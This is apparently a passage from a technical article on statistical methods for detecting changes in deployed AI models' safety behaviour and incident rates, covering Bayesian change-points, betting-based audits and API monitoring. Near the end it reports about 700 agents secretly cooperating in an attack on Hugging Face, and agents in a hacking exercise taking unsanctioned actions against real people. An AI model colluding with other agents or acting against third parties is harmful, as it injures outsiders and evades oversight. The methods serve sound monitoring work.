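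The prior on the unsafe rate matters as much. A developer who wants to appear neutral might choose Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. With this prior and a hazard of 1/10, the probability of a change at the fourth version drops from 26% to 4%. The uniform prior spreads the new segment's predictions over counts from 0 to 500, so it gives very little probability to a count of 20. A vague prior favours "no change", so a safety team should choose a prior that reflects the rates its models have had.

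A prior that suited the first versions can also become outdated. Yoshizawa (2022), in *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts*, compared two artificial series with nine jumps each. In one, the level kept returning to zero, and the standard algorithm detected every jump without delay. In the other, the level mostly climbed, and detection got worse as the data moved away from the values that were likely under the prior. Yoshizawa's remedy is to reset the starting level after each detected change. A developer using a Beta(1, 49) prior could have this problem if a model family's unsafe rate has drifted to 12%, because that prior gives rates above 10% a probability of only 0.6%.

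### Ordinary differences between releases

The 99.8% from the 2,000-prompt calculation depends on the unsafe rate being exactly constant within a segment. Ordinary variation between releases violates that assumption, as it did for the Shewhart chart, and the method then flags this variation as a change.

Adding a layer to the model fixes this. Each segment has an average rate, each version's rate varies around that average, and the count depends on the version's rate. In the table below, the version rates follow a beta distribution around the segment average, which still has a Beta(1, 49) prior.

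| Standard deviation of ordinary releases | Probability of a change at the fourth version |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 points | about 25% |
| 1 point | about 8% |

*Illustration: 2,000 prompts per version, hazard 1/10. The standard deviations apply when the segment average is 2%.*

If the standard deviation is one percentage point, the probability of a change falls slightly below the 10% assumed in advance once the fourth version's result is included. A rate of 4% is then unusual but still plausible for a segment that averages about 2%. Three earlier versions are too few to estimate the standard deviation well, so the developer should give it a prior too and include that uncertainty when calculating the probability of a change.

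Non-Bayesian methods can have the same problem. In *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, Romano, Rigaill and Runge (2020) warn that default software, which often assumes independent noise and a constant mean between changes, can greatly overestimate the number of changes. Their method allows the mean to drift as a random walk between changes and neighbouring errors to be correlated. This may suit model versions built from their predecessors better than assuming independent noise, but it requires estimating more parameters from a short series.

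### One bad score

The standard method tends to flag a change-point when a single score is an outlier, perhaps because the judge malfunctioned for a day. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) shows this with the Dow Jones index on the day of the 2013 "Twitter flash crash", when prices briefly plunged. The standard algorithm detected three change-points that day, and the paper's robust version detected none.

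Using a distribution with heavier tails hardly helps with outliers. *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2018) explains that the decision to declare a change-point depends on the ratio between the outlier's probability in the old segment and its probability in a new one. Heavier tails raise both probabilities, so the ratio barely changes.

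They change the updating rule instead. In ordinary Bayesian updating, an observation has more influence the further it lies from the model's prediction. Under their rule, influence grows with distance at first and then declines, so extreme outliers have little effect. For regression models, they prove that suitable settings prevent any single observation from making a change more probable than no change. On real data, the share of false change-points fell from over 90% to zero. Their method is slow because it needs approximations at every step. Altamirano and colleagues get similar protection from a different rule with exact updates, which ran more than ten times faster.

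This protection also delays a safety team's detection of real regressions. When a new version is worse, its first score is also a single observation far from the rest, so a detector that never reacts to one such score has to wait for another version, which takes two months at six releases a year. The developer can usually do better by rerunning the battery on the suspect version and checking a sample of the judge's labels, since a real shift would recur and a malfunction probably would not.

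### From a probability to an alarm

Adams and MacKay did not say when to raise an alarm. Alami, Maillard and Féraud (2020) write in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay* that the algorithm "performs no detection at all". Yoshizawa and several others signal a change when the most probable run length stops growing. In the running example with a hazard of 1/10, that happens at the fifth version, where a segment of two versions (46%) becomes more probable than a segment of five (42%). With a hazard of 1/2, it happens at the fourth version.

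Nothing in this rule limits how often it gives a false alarm. Alami and colleagues found almost no earlier analysis of the original method's false alarms or detection delay, so they built a variant that they could analyse. It handles yes-or-no observations, such as safe and unsafe replies, and compares the hypothesis that nothing has changed since the last restart with every later starting point. If a later one gains more weight, the algorithm declares a change and restarts. With suitable settings, the probability of any false alarm before the next real change stays below a chosen δ. The proof assumes independent replies with a constant unsafe rate until the change, so it does not cover ordinary differences between releases. (Guarantees that survive repeated looks at the data are the subject of the next section.)

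A Bayesian would reply that a false-alarm rate is the wrong thing to fix in advance, because the right rate depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that something is wrong, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Staying silent has an expected cost of pM, and raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

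The probability that the present rate exceeds the tolerated limit, say 3%, is a better choice for p than the probability of a change, which also covers improvements. If the fourth version had given only three unsafe replies, the probability of a change would have been 35%, higher than for the actual count of 20. The same run-length calculation gives the probability that the rate exceeds the limit. For the actual count, it is 29% with a hazard of 1/10 and 67% with a hazard of 1/2.

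Suppose a needless investigation costs $20,000 and leaving an unsafe version in use costs $180,000. The alarm level is then 20/(20 + 180) = 10%, and both hazards lead to an alarm. At a probability of 29%, staying silent would cost $52,000 on average and an alarm would cost $14,000. If a miss cost only $30,000, the alarm level would be 40%, and the developer would investigate with a hazard of 1/2 but not with a hazard of 1/10. The costs therefore settle the decision only when they are unequal enough that all plausible hazards lead to the same choice. This may well be the case for serious harms, although the cost of a miss is hard to estimate.

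This rule treats each release as a separate decision. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved the sequential problem, in which waiting for more data is an option but each further observation after a change adds to the cost. As *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) recounts, he minimised

P(false alarm) + λ · E(detection delay)

where λ is the cost of one observation's delay relative to the cost of a false alarm. If the analyst knows the distributions before and after the change, and the hazard is constant, the best possible rule is to signal when the probability of a change crosses a fixed level. Setting that level at 1 − α keeps the probability of a false alarm below α.

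A Bayesian can therefore have a guarantee, but it holds only on average over the change times that are plausible under the prior, and it fails if the hazard is badly wrong. It can also mean a long wait before an alarm. In the running example with a hazard of 1/10, the probability that at least one change has occurred is only 82% after the sixth version. A developer who had set α at 5% would still be waiting, with the third version with a 4% unsafe rate already in use.

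## Repeated testing of a deployed model

A developer can rerun the battery on a deployed model every day, and so can a regulator or a customer who suspects that the provider has changed it. A test that gives few false alarms when used once will give many when used daily. (Numbers about the developer with 500 prompts are again illustrative.)

### Why a daily 5% test ends in a false alarm

If the developer tests an unchanged model each day at the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after two weeks, 79% after a month and 95% after two months.

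Pooling all the replies so far and testing the total each day makes false alarms accumulate more slowly but doesn't prevent them. With normally distributed data, if the metric hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false alarm from a 5% test is about 19% after ten looks and 37% after 100, and it keeps rising towards certainty. A developer who stops at the first significant result would then be stopping when the noise happened to be largest so far.

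Dividing the 5% among a fixed number of days keeps the total at 5%. But the developer then has to choose the last day in advance, and a small, lasting rise may never stand out on any single day. For deployed models, Xie recommends "anytime-valid" methods, whose error guarantee holds however often the analyst checks and whenever they stop.

### Testing by betting

One way to get such a guarantee is to treat the test as a series of bets. A bettor starts with $1 and stakes it, reply after reply, on the claim that the unsafe rate has risen above 2%. In the running example, an unsafe reply could multiply the bettor's wealth by 0.04/0.02 = 2, and a safe reply by 0.96/0.98 = 0.980. If the true rate is 2%, the average factor is

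0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.980 = 1

so the bet is fair and the bettor can't expect to gain. If the rate is below 2%, the bettor loses on average. If it is 4%, wealth tends to grow, and a large fortune is evidence that the rate has risen.

These factors are likelihood ratios, and CUSUM adds up their logarithms. The bettor may use other bets and change them as data arrive, as long as each bet is placed before the reply it concerns and its average factor is at most 1 while nothing has changed. Statisticians call the resulting wealth an e-process. It is never negative, and while nothing has changed, its expected value never exceeds the starting $1.

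The alarm comes when wealth W reaches 1/α, which is $20 for α = 5%. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, limits the probability of this ever happening to an unchanged model:

P(Wₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

Fair bets can't turn $1 into an average of more than $1, whatever rule the bettor uses for stopping. If an unchanged model took the bettor to $20 with a probability of 10%, a bettor who stopped on reaching $20 would have at least $2 on average, which is impossible. The guarantee therefore holds even if a developer checks after every reply, stops early or decides to continue for another month.

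If the rate is 4% from the start, the bettor reaches $20 after roughly 400 replies on average. Reaching $20 that quickly depends on knowing the old rate. If the baseline was really 2.4%, the bets are slightly favourable even though nothing has changed, and the chance of ever giving a false alarm rises from about 4% to about 19%.

### A cap on false alarms or a long average wait

The single bettor does badly when the change comes late. Fair bets keep the average amount of money constant only because a few lucky streaks make up for many losses. At an unsafe rate of 2%, the bettor typically loses about 96% of its remaining money on each day of 500 replies. If the rate rises to 4% after 100 days at 2%, the bettor needs about 81 days at the higher rate to recover its losses and reach $20.

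The bettor can avoid this by dividing the dollar in advance among bets that start on different days, with a share of 1/[j(j + 1)] for the bet that starts on day j. The shares add up to one dollar, so Ville's inequality still applies. The bet that starts on day 101 has only about a hundredth of a cent, but it hasn't lost anything yet, and it reaches $20 in a little over three days.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give each new bet a full dollar instead. The total stake then grows by a dollar a day, so the expected total after t days is at most t dollars instead of one. They define an e-detector as any process M that is never negative and satisfies

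E(M_τ) ≤ E(τ)

for every stopping time τ while nothing has changed. If the alarm comes when M first reaches 1/α, then M_τ is at least 1/α, and so E(τ) is at least 1/α too. The guarantee is therefore a minimum average run length, as for a control chart.

Shin and colleagues combine the bets in two ways. Adding up all the wealth gives a classical method called the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, and taking the richest bettor gives CUSUM:

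- sum: Mₜ = Lₜ (Mₜ₋₁ + 1)
- maximum: Mₜ = Lₜ max(Mₜ₋₁, 1)

Here Lₜ is the factor by which day t's replies multiply the wealth of every bettor in play, and M₀ is 0.

| Method | Guarantee while nothing changes | Delay after 100 quiet days |
|---|---|---|
| One bettor from day 1, alarm at $20 | at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm | 81 days |
| One dollar spread over starting days, alarm at $20 | at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm | 3.1 days |
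| A new dollar every day, alarm at $1,000 | first false alarm after at least 1,000 days on average | 1.8 days |

*Illustration: 500 independent replies a day, with a rise from 2% to 4%.*

The two guarantees are easy to confuse because both use α. With α = 5%, a cap means that at least 95% of monitors never give a false alarm, while a run-length bound means that the average wait before a false alarm is at least 20 days. Even if the average wait is 1,000 days, the probability of a false alarm in the first year can be as high as 37%. A regulator whose alarm starts legal proceedings would want the cap, but a developer who can easily check an alarm may prefer the run-length bound because it detects changes sooner.

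In practice, an e-detector improves on the older charts because it doesn't require an exact model of the data. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this by monitoring the point difference in each of the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games. They assumed only that no game ends with a difference of more than 80 points and that the team's average difference was −1 or worse before the change. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector signalled during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

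The analyst still has to set some bound on what counts as normal behaviour, which is hard for a new system. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, replace the known baseline with a sample of normal data. Their proof holds only as the sample size approaches infinity, but in their experiments as few as 30 examples kept false alarms under control. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also covers cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown.

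### An auditing test for language models

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) applies testing by betting to this problem. The test is meant for a company that keeps fine-tuning a model after its safety evaluation, or a regulator who certified a model and can reach it only through an API. It compares the current model directly with the original, so users don't have to estimate the old rate.

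The algorithm starts with a wealth of 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Send the next prompt to both models.
2. Score each reply between 0 and 1, for instance with a toxicity classifier. Call the original model's score b and the current model's score b′.
3. Multiply the wealth by S = [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε.
4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, stop and report a change.
5. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far and return to step 1.

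φ is a small neural network that learns to tell the two sets of scores apart. Its output always lies strictly between −1/2 and 1/2, so the wealth stays positive. If the two models have the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, and with ε = 0 the factor S averages 1. At every step φ has seen only earlier prompts, which prevents it from fitting the noise in the pair it bets on.

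The tolerance ε allows for small differences between models. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce. If that distance is at most ε, the average of S is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε. This bound never exceeds 1, so the false-alarm guarantee covers every model within the tolerance.

The experiments applied the strict version of the test, with ε = 0, to Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning to remove safety training produced ten corrupted checkpoints of each model. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection, and Google's Perspective API scored the replies for toxicity. With α at 5% and up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original Llama in almost 80% of runs. Detecting checkpoints further from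 the original took fewer prompts, often only hundreds.

Hundreds of prompts are generally enough to detect a large change in a score that takes many values, but detecting a small change in the rate of rare failures takes more. In the running example, the best possible bet needs roughly 900 prompts on average to detect a rise from 2% to 4%, with one reply from each model to every prompt. A network that has to learn the bet from the data will need more.

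Richter and colleagues also compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. Over 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%, meaning at most one run per model gave a false alarm. Twenty-four runs are too few to establish a rate that low, so confidence in it rests mainly on the proof.

For the tolerant version, they fine-tuned Llama 3 on groups of unrelated tasks, which made it more toxic. The model trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences was the most toxic, even more than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. They set ε at 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, and the test detected all five fine-tuned models in every run. As ε rose towards a model's actual distance from the original, the test detected that model less often.

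The guarantee then depends on measuring distances correctly. The test signalled in 3 of 24 runs for one fine-tuned model, at two settings of ε that should have tolerated it. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more signals would occur about 12% of the time, so this result could be due to chance or to an error in the estimated distance.

A long quiet period also weakens the tolerant version, because step 3 divides the wealth by e^ε even if φ finds nothing to bet on. At ε = 0.0038, that removes 98% of the wealth over 1,000 prompts. A regulator who tests for months would need to start new bets regularly, as an e-detector does. The regulator would also need to keep access to the original model or save its replies.

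The test flags any sufficiently large change in the scores, including an improvement. Richter and colleagues warn that it can miss highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase activates, and that some behaviours, including deception, have no reliable scoring function.

### Labels only where two models differ

Human labels usually cost more than model replies. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, saves labels by examining only the inputs on which the old and new models answer differently. As in McNemar's test, inputs on which the models agree don't affect the difference in their error rates. The error rate therefore can't have risen by more than D, here the share of inputs with different answers.

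Counting disagreements requires no labels. The method first tracks an upper limit on D, the rate at which the two models disagree, and certifies the update immediately if that limit falls below the tolerated rise in errors. For example, if the models differ on at most 0.4% of inputs, the new model's error rate can be at most 0.4 percentage points higher.

If D is too large for that, reviewers label a random selection of the disagreements. A labeled input that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The method then computes a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true change in the error rate. It certifies the update when the whole interval lies below the tolerance and raises an alarm when the whole interval lies above zero. A second model may set each disagreement's chance of selection,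 and bad choices will waste labels without invalidating the result. Reviewers must not select a case because its outcome already looked bad, for instance after a user complaint.

In the main experiment, 660 streams had an injected regression of at least two percentage points, and the method flagged 651 of them within 5,000 inputs. The median alarm came after 964 inputs. The nine streams it missed had regressions of 2.0 to 3.3 points. It raised no false alarms in 2,406 streams where the new model was no worse.

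These results come from classifiers, not chatbots. Balachandran trained small classification layers on features extracted by larger models from film reviews, documents and images, then created regressions by corrupting the training labels or crudely compressing the layer. At least 30% of the 660 streams had losses of around 14 points or more. A separate set of 70 updates used Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify reviews and news articles. The method caught about 92% of the regressions in this set, again without a false alarm.

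Audits of harmless updates needed far fewer labels. With a tolerance of one point, 56% of 1,672 audits needed none. Where the models differed on more than 1% of inputs, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling inputs at random.

This method would suit a content filter that sorts messages into "allow" and "block". It doesn't suit a chatbot's free text, because two versions rarely produce identical replies and a judge has to assess them. Reducing each reply to "refused" or "answered" doesn't help, because it hides changes in the content of the answers. Balachandran excludes judged, open-ended text from the guarantee.

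The method can cover a series of updates by splitting the permitted error among them. But small tolerated rises can still add up, as they can whenever each version is compared only with the previous one. The guarantee also assumes that the input distribution stays the same. When Balachandran made the inputs change in sudden bursts, the 95% confidence sequence missed the moving average it was meant to track in 16% of streams. Restarting it every 2,000 inputs reduced that to 6.5% of the restarted windows.

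### Changes behind a fixed name

An outsider often has no second model to compare with, and may not know that an update has happened. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for such changes with "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response. At temperature 0, most prompts give the same first token every time, even after a slight change to the model. On a border input, rounding and batching effects make the first token vary between requests, and a tiny change in the model can break the tie.

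Their proof treats the signal-to-noise ratio of a small change in the model's parameters. As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio falls to zero if one token leads and, for almost every kind of small change, grows without limit if several are tied. The method needs no knowledge of the model's internals:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep those that give more than one first token.
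2. Sample each of the chosen prompts 50 times to record the normal mix of tokens.
3. At each later check, sample five of these prompts three times each and compare the mix with the record.

Using several prompts matters because three samples from one prompt are weak evidence. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples agree by chance a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, every set of three would agree only about once in 1,000 checks.

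Chauvin and colleagues first tested the method on nine open models that they had altered by known amounts. They measured accuracy as the probability that an altered model scores higher than an unaltered one, so guessing would give 50%. With hourly checks, which would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, the method's accuracy was 90%. The best other method that also used only the output text reached 61% at the same cost. The method's accuracy was still 87% when the only alteration was a single step of fine-tuning.

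They then monitored 53 commercial endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider, once a day for 23 days. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. The log-probability tracking described earlier is cheaper. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* reports a cost of $0.14 a year for hourly checks of GPT-4.1. But this method works only where the provider reveals token probabilities, and many don't.

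Eight of the 53 endpoints changed. To count as a change, the difference from the record had to stay below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. This rule filters out brief glitches but delays any alarm by at least four days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the eight changes, a redirect that began in January 2026 and sent requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. Two other changes, both to DeepSeek-V3 endpoints, may reflect a similar replacement. Nobody outside the providers knows the true history of the remaining five, so the study has no false-alarm rate for commercial endpoints.

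The method has limits. In a separate survey of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on only 78%. A fault that affects only some requests is also hard to detect. At a rate of 16%, it would affect only two or three of the 15 samples in a check.

### A changed model and a changed risk

Border inputs test whether the served model is exactly the same as before. An alarm could mean that the provider removed the safety training or moved the same model to different hardware. The Mistral model was replaced by a completely different product, but the border inputs do not show whether the new one is more dangerous.

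A test that detects no change is equally limited as evidence about risk. A provider could weaken a separate filter that blocks harmful requests without affecting the first token of the reply to a short, harmless prompt. Behaviour in long conversations could also get worse without a visible difference at the start.

The developer could still use the cheap detector as a trigger, monitoring border inputs every hour and running the safety battery only after an alarm. If replies average 300 tokens, running the 500 prompts every hour at the average price in the 53-endpoint study would cost about $1,600 a year for output alone, before paying a judge. That study found eight changes among its endpoints in 23 days, a rate of two or three per endpoint per year. The developer would still need an occasional scheduled run to catch changes that the border inputs don't reveal.

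### Evidence from successive tests

The best-known early study of changes in a deployed model is *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. As Kaplan recounts, they compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. They also reported how often a version gave a different answer when asked the same question again (2.8% and 7.0%), which gives some idea of the noise. Those models are long out of date, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

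In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations. Two research assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. When Kirgis and colleagues retested ChatGPT-5 two months later under the same API name, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

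The model name was "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI can point at a newer model at any time, so an update is a natural explanation for the change. The size of the change is less certain. The main comparison had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and access method, and the two graders' scores for overall harmful and helpful behaviour correlated at only 0.52. Kaplan notes that neither this study nor the 2023 one states how small a change it could detect. Kimi K2, which simulated the user, was also a hosted model, so a change in it could also have affected the conversations.

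Kirgis and colleagues also found that API results did not reliably reflect what ordinary users see. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT interface, while for ChatGPT-5 the interface was somewhat worse than the API. A regulator that monitors only the API could therefore miss a change that affects the public, or report a change that doesn't affect them.

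### A silent update inferred from eight repeats

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (June 2026) blamed a silent update of GPT-4o for the disappearance of a result within weeks. In the experiment, an AI agent chose among 11 ways of answering, such as working step by step. GPT-4o compared each answer with a standard one, and ways of answering that won received more weight. Liu used a coefficient to measure whether training on text tasks changed the weights the agent later reached on visual tasks, with zero meaning no effect.

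In May, eight repeats gave coefficients between 0.74 and 1.74, averaging 1.18. In June, eight repeats of the same protocol all gave exactly zero. The model's name, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", was unchanged and included a date, which normally indicates a fixed version. Liu concluded that a silent update was "the only plausible explanation".

Chance would separate two groups of eight this completely only about once in 6,400 times, so the difference is not sampling noise. But the eight June repeats shared the same software, period and proxy service (api2d), and a problem with any of these could have affected all eight. As evidence about the cause, the two groups therefore amount to one observation in May and one in June.

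The exact zeros also suggest a fault. Two training runs with different starting points should almost never end with identical weights, because the agent picks its way of answering at random. In Liu's baseline, even a judge that chose winners at random left the weights clearly uneven. The weights would match if they never moved, for instance because the program did not receive the judge's verdicts or could not read them. Liu excluded another GPT-4o result, with zero accuracy and perfectly even weights, as a data artefact. Zeros also made up 83% and 97% of the repeats in two experiments with other judge models, so the software may produce them for reasons unrelated to GPT-4o.

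The same paper contains the strongest evidence against a lasting update. On 27 June, Liu reran the experiment through DMXAPI, another service offering the supposedly updated model. The effect returned, with coefficients of 0.99 and 1.17 for the two directions of transfer, similar to the results from May. Liu takes this as proof that the effect was not an artefact of the proxy. OpenAI could have reversed an update, or the two services could have supplied different models, but a temporary fault at api2d or in the June software explains the results at least as well. The paper also lists a replication through the official API as completed in one place and as not attempted in another.

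Two inexpensive controls would have narrowed the possibilities. Sending border inputs through api2d in both months could have shown whether the served model had changed. Giving the judge a few pairs of answers with an obvious winner would have shown whether its verdicts were still reaching the program.

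## Shifts in incident rates

A developer can check a surprising safety test score by rerunning the test, but can't do the same for a surprising incident count. Suppose the developer in the running example also offers a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands for users. Monitors flag four harmful actions in one month and 12 in a later month. (Numbers about this developer are again illustrative.) The agent may have become more dangerous, but its use may have tripled, or a new monitor may be catching actions that the old one missed.

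The expected number of recorded incidents is a product of three quantities:

μ = λ E q

The number of recorded incidents depends on E, λ and q. E is the exposure, or amount of use, measured in sessions, agent-hours or miles driven. λ, the risk parameter, is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and q is the share of incidents that somebody notices and records. The count alone doesn't show which of the three has changed. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, give the same three factors as the reason a rise in public incident reports is hard to interpret.

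### Charts that allow for exposure

If incidents happen independently at a steady rate, the number X in a period follows a Poisson distribution:

P(X = x) = e^(−μ) μˣ / x!

Its variance equals its mean, so a month with four expected incidents has a standard deviation of two. To allow for growing use, the developer plots incidents per unit of exposure, which quality engineers call a u-chart. For a period with exposure Eₜ and a baseline rate of λ̄, the limits are

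λ̄ ± 3 √(λ̄ / Eₜ)

With a baseline of 4 incidents per million sessions, the upper limit is 10 per million in a month with one million sessions and 7.5 per million in a month with three million. Twelve incidents in three million sessions match the baseline rate, but a chart of raw counts with its limit still at 10 would have given a false alarm.

A Poisson CUSUM accumulates evidence across months, with the same floor at zero as before. Each month adds

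X log(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀) E

to the total. To detect a doubling from 4 to 8 per million, each incident adds 0.693 and each million sessions subtracts 4. A threshold of 4.6, the logarithm of 100, guarantees an average of at least 100 months between false alarms.

| Month | Sessions (millions) | Incidents | Per million (upper limit) | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 4.0 (10.0) | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7 | 4.7 (8.9) | 0 |
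| 3 | 2.0 | 7 | 3.5 (8.2) | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 17 | 6.8 (7.8) | 1.78 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 22 | 7.3 (7.5) | 5.03 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 26 | 7.4 (7.2) | 9.05 |

*Illustration: the true rate doubles from 4 to 8 per million at the fourth month.*

The CUSUM signals in the fifth month and the u-chart in the sixth.

Both charts assume that q stays the same. A developer who installs a better monitor can keep running the old one on the same sessions for a while to measure how much of the rise comes from the new monitor.

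The u-chart works poorly when counts are very low. If a month has fewer than nine expected incidents, the lower limit falls below zero, so even a month with no incidents can't signal an improvement. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* lists such meaningless limits and extra false alarms among the reasons engineers use other charts for very rare defects.

### Charts of the gaps between incidents

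The alternative is to plot one point per incident. A t-chart plots the time since the previous incident, and a g-chart plots the number of uses since then. The g-chart is better for a product whose use is growing, because the time between incidents shrinks as use grows even if the rate per use is constant.

With a baseline of 4 per million, the average gap is 250,000 sessions. For rare incidents, the standard deviation of the gaps is about equal to their average, so the three-sigma limits are one million sessions and a number below zero. Suppose the developer observes these 11 gaps, in thousands of sessions:

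310, 90, 420, 180, 250, 120, 60, 150, 40, 95, 135

No gap exceeds the upper limit, and the lower limit is too low for any gap to fall below it. But the last six gaps are all short. They total 600,000 sessions, in which the baseline rate would produce an average of 2.4 incidents. At that rate, six or more incidents would occur in that many sessions 3.6% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that because the developer picked the starting point after seeing the gaps.

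*SPC Charts for Rare Events* recommends the g-chart mainly for detecting improvement, which shows up as long gaps. In its example, on babies born with a lack of oxygen, a signal would take at least 518 deliveries in a row without a case. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* argues, more optimistically, that g-charts may detect changes sooner because they don't start afresh every month, as a chart of proportions does. That advantage helps little in detecting a rise if the developer judges each gap separately. If the impossible lower limit were replaced with one that gives false alarms as rarely as a normal three-sigma limit, the new limit would be about 340 sessions. If the incident rate then doubled, only one gap in 370 would be that short.

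Adding up the gaps works better. In a CUSUM for a doubled rate, each incident adds 0.693 and each gap subtracts its length divided by 250,000. After the 11 gaps above, the total is only 1.76. A threshold of 4.6 guarantees an average of at least 100 incidents between false alarms here. With that threshold, the CUSUM takes a little over 20 incidents on average to detect a doubling.

### How many incidents a conclusion needs

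If N sessions produce no incident, the formula given earlier for charts without alarms gives a 95% upper bound on the incident rate of about 3/N for large N (the rule of three). Ten thousand sessions without an incident are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000. To show that the rate is below one per million, the developer needs three million sessions without an incident. If the monitor catches only half of all incidents, the bound on the true rate doubles to 6/N.

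To compare two periods with equal exposure, it helps to take square roots, because the square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about 1/2 whatever the rate. The difference between two such roots has a standard deviation of about 0.71. As in the comparison of two versions, a shift must equal 2.8 standard deviations for 80% power. If the rate is multiplied by R, the expected number of incidents in the first period must therefore be

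n = 3.92 / (√R − 1)²

| Rate multiplied by | Expected incidents before | Expected incidents after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 430 | 520 |
| 1.5 | 78 | 117 |
| 2 | 23 | 46 |
| 3 | 7 | 22 |

*80% power, two-sided test at the 5% level, equal exposure in both periods.*

A developer that records four incidents a month needs about six months of baseline data to detect a doubling of the rate and, if use stays level, six more months of data after the change. If a long record already establishes the old rate precisely, about 23 incidents after the change are enough. Because detection depends on the number of incidents, a developer with ten times as many users can detect the change in a tenth of the time.

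### One event with 700 agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents secretly cooperated in an attack on the software repository Hugging Face, according to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă*, a Romanian report that relays the Guardian's coverage. A developer who counts misbehaving agents would record about 700 incidents, which the Poisson model treats as independent even though the agents were working together.

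Suppose that events occur independently and that each one involves K agents. The variance of the total number of agents is then larger than the mean by the factor

φ = E(K²) / E(K)

which plays the same role as the design effect for paraphrased prompts. If 99 events involve one agent each and one event involves 700, the total is 799 agents and φ is about 613. The 799 agents carry as much information about the rate as 1.3 independent incidents would. One more such event, or one fewer, would nearly double the total or reduce it to about a hundred.

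It is therefore better to count the attack as one event and record its size separately, as a measure of severity. Smaller clusters also affect the count needed to detect a change. If every event involves three agents and the developer counts agents, φ is 3, and detecting a doubling takes about 69 agents before the change and 138 after it.

What is counted also affects how far public data depart from the Poisson model. Abraham and colleagues counted autonomous-vehicle incidents by the month they happened and found a variance only 1.2 times the mean, but elsewhere in the same paper they give factors of 12 to 14. The larger figures apparently come from counts by date of report, where a single crash can generate dozens of news stories. With a factor of 13, the control limits would have to be 3.6 times as far from the centre line as under the Poisson model.

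### Rates with a known denominator

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is unusual in giving both the number of unwanted actions and the number of opportunities for them. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times in total across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

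Mythos 5 took such an action in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). If the runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The other five models took no such action in a combined 44 runs, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on their combined rate is about 7%.

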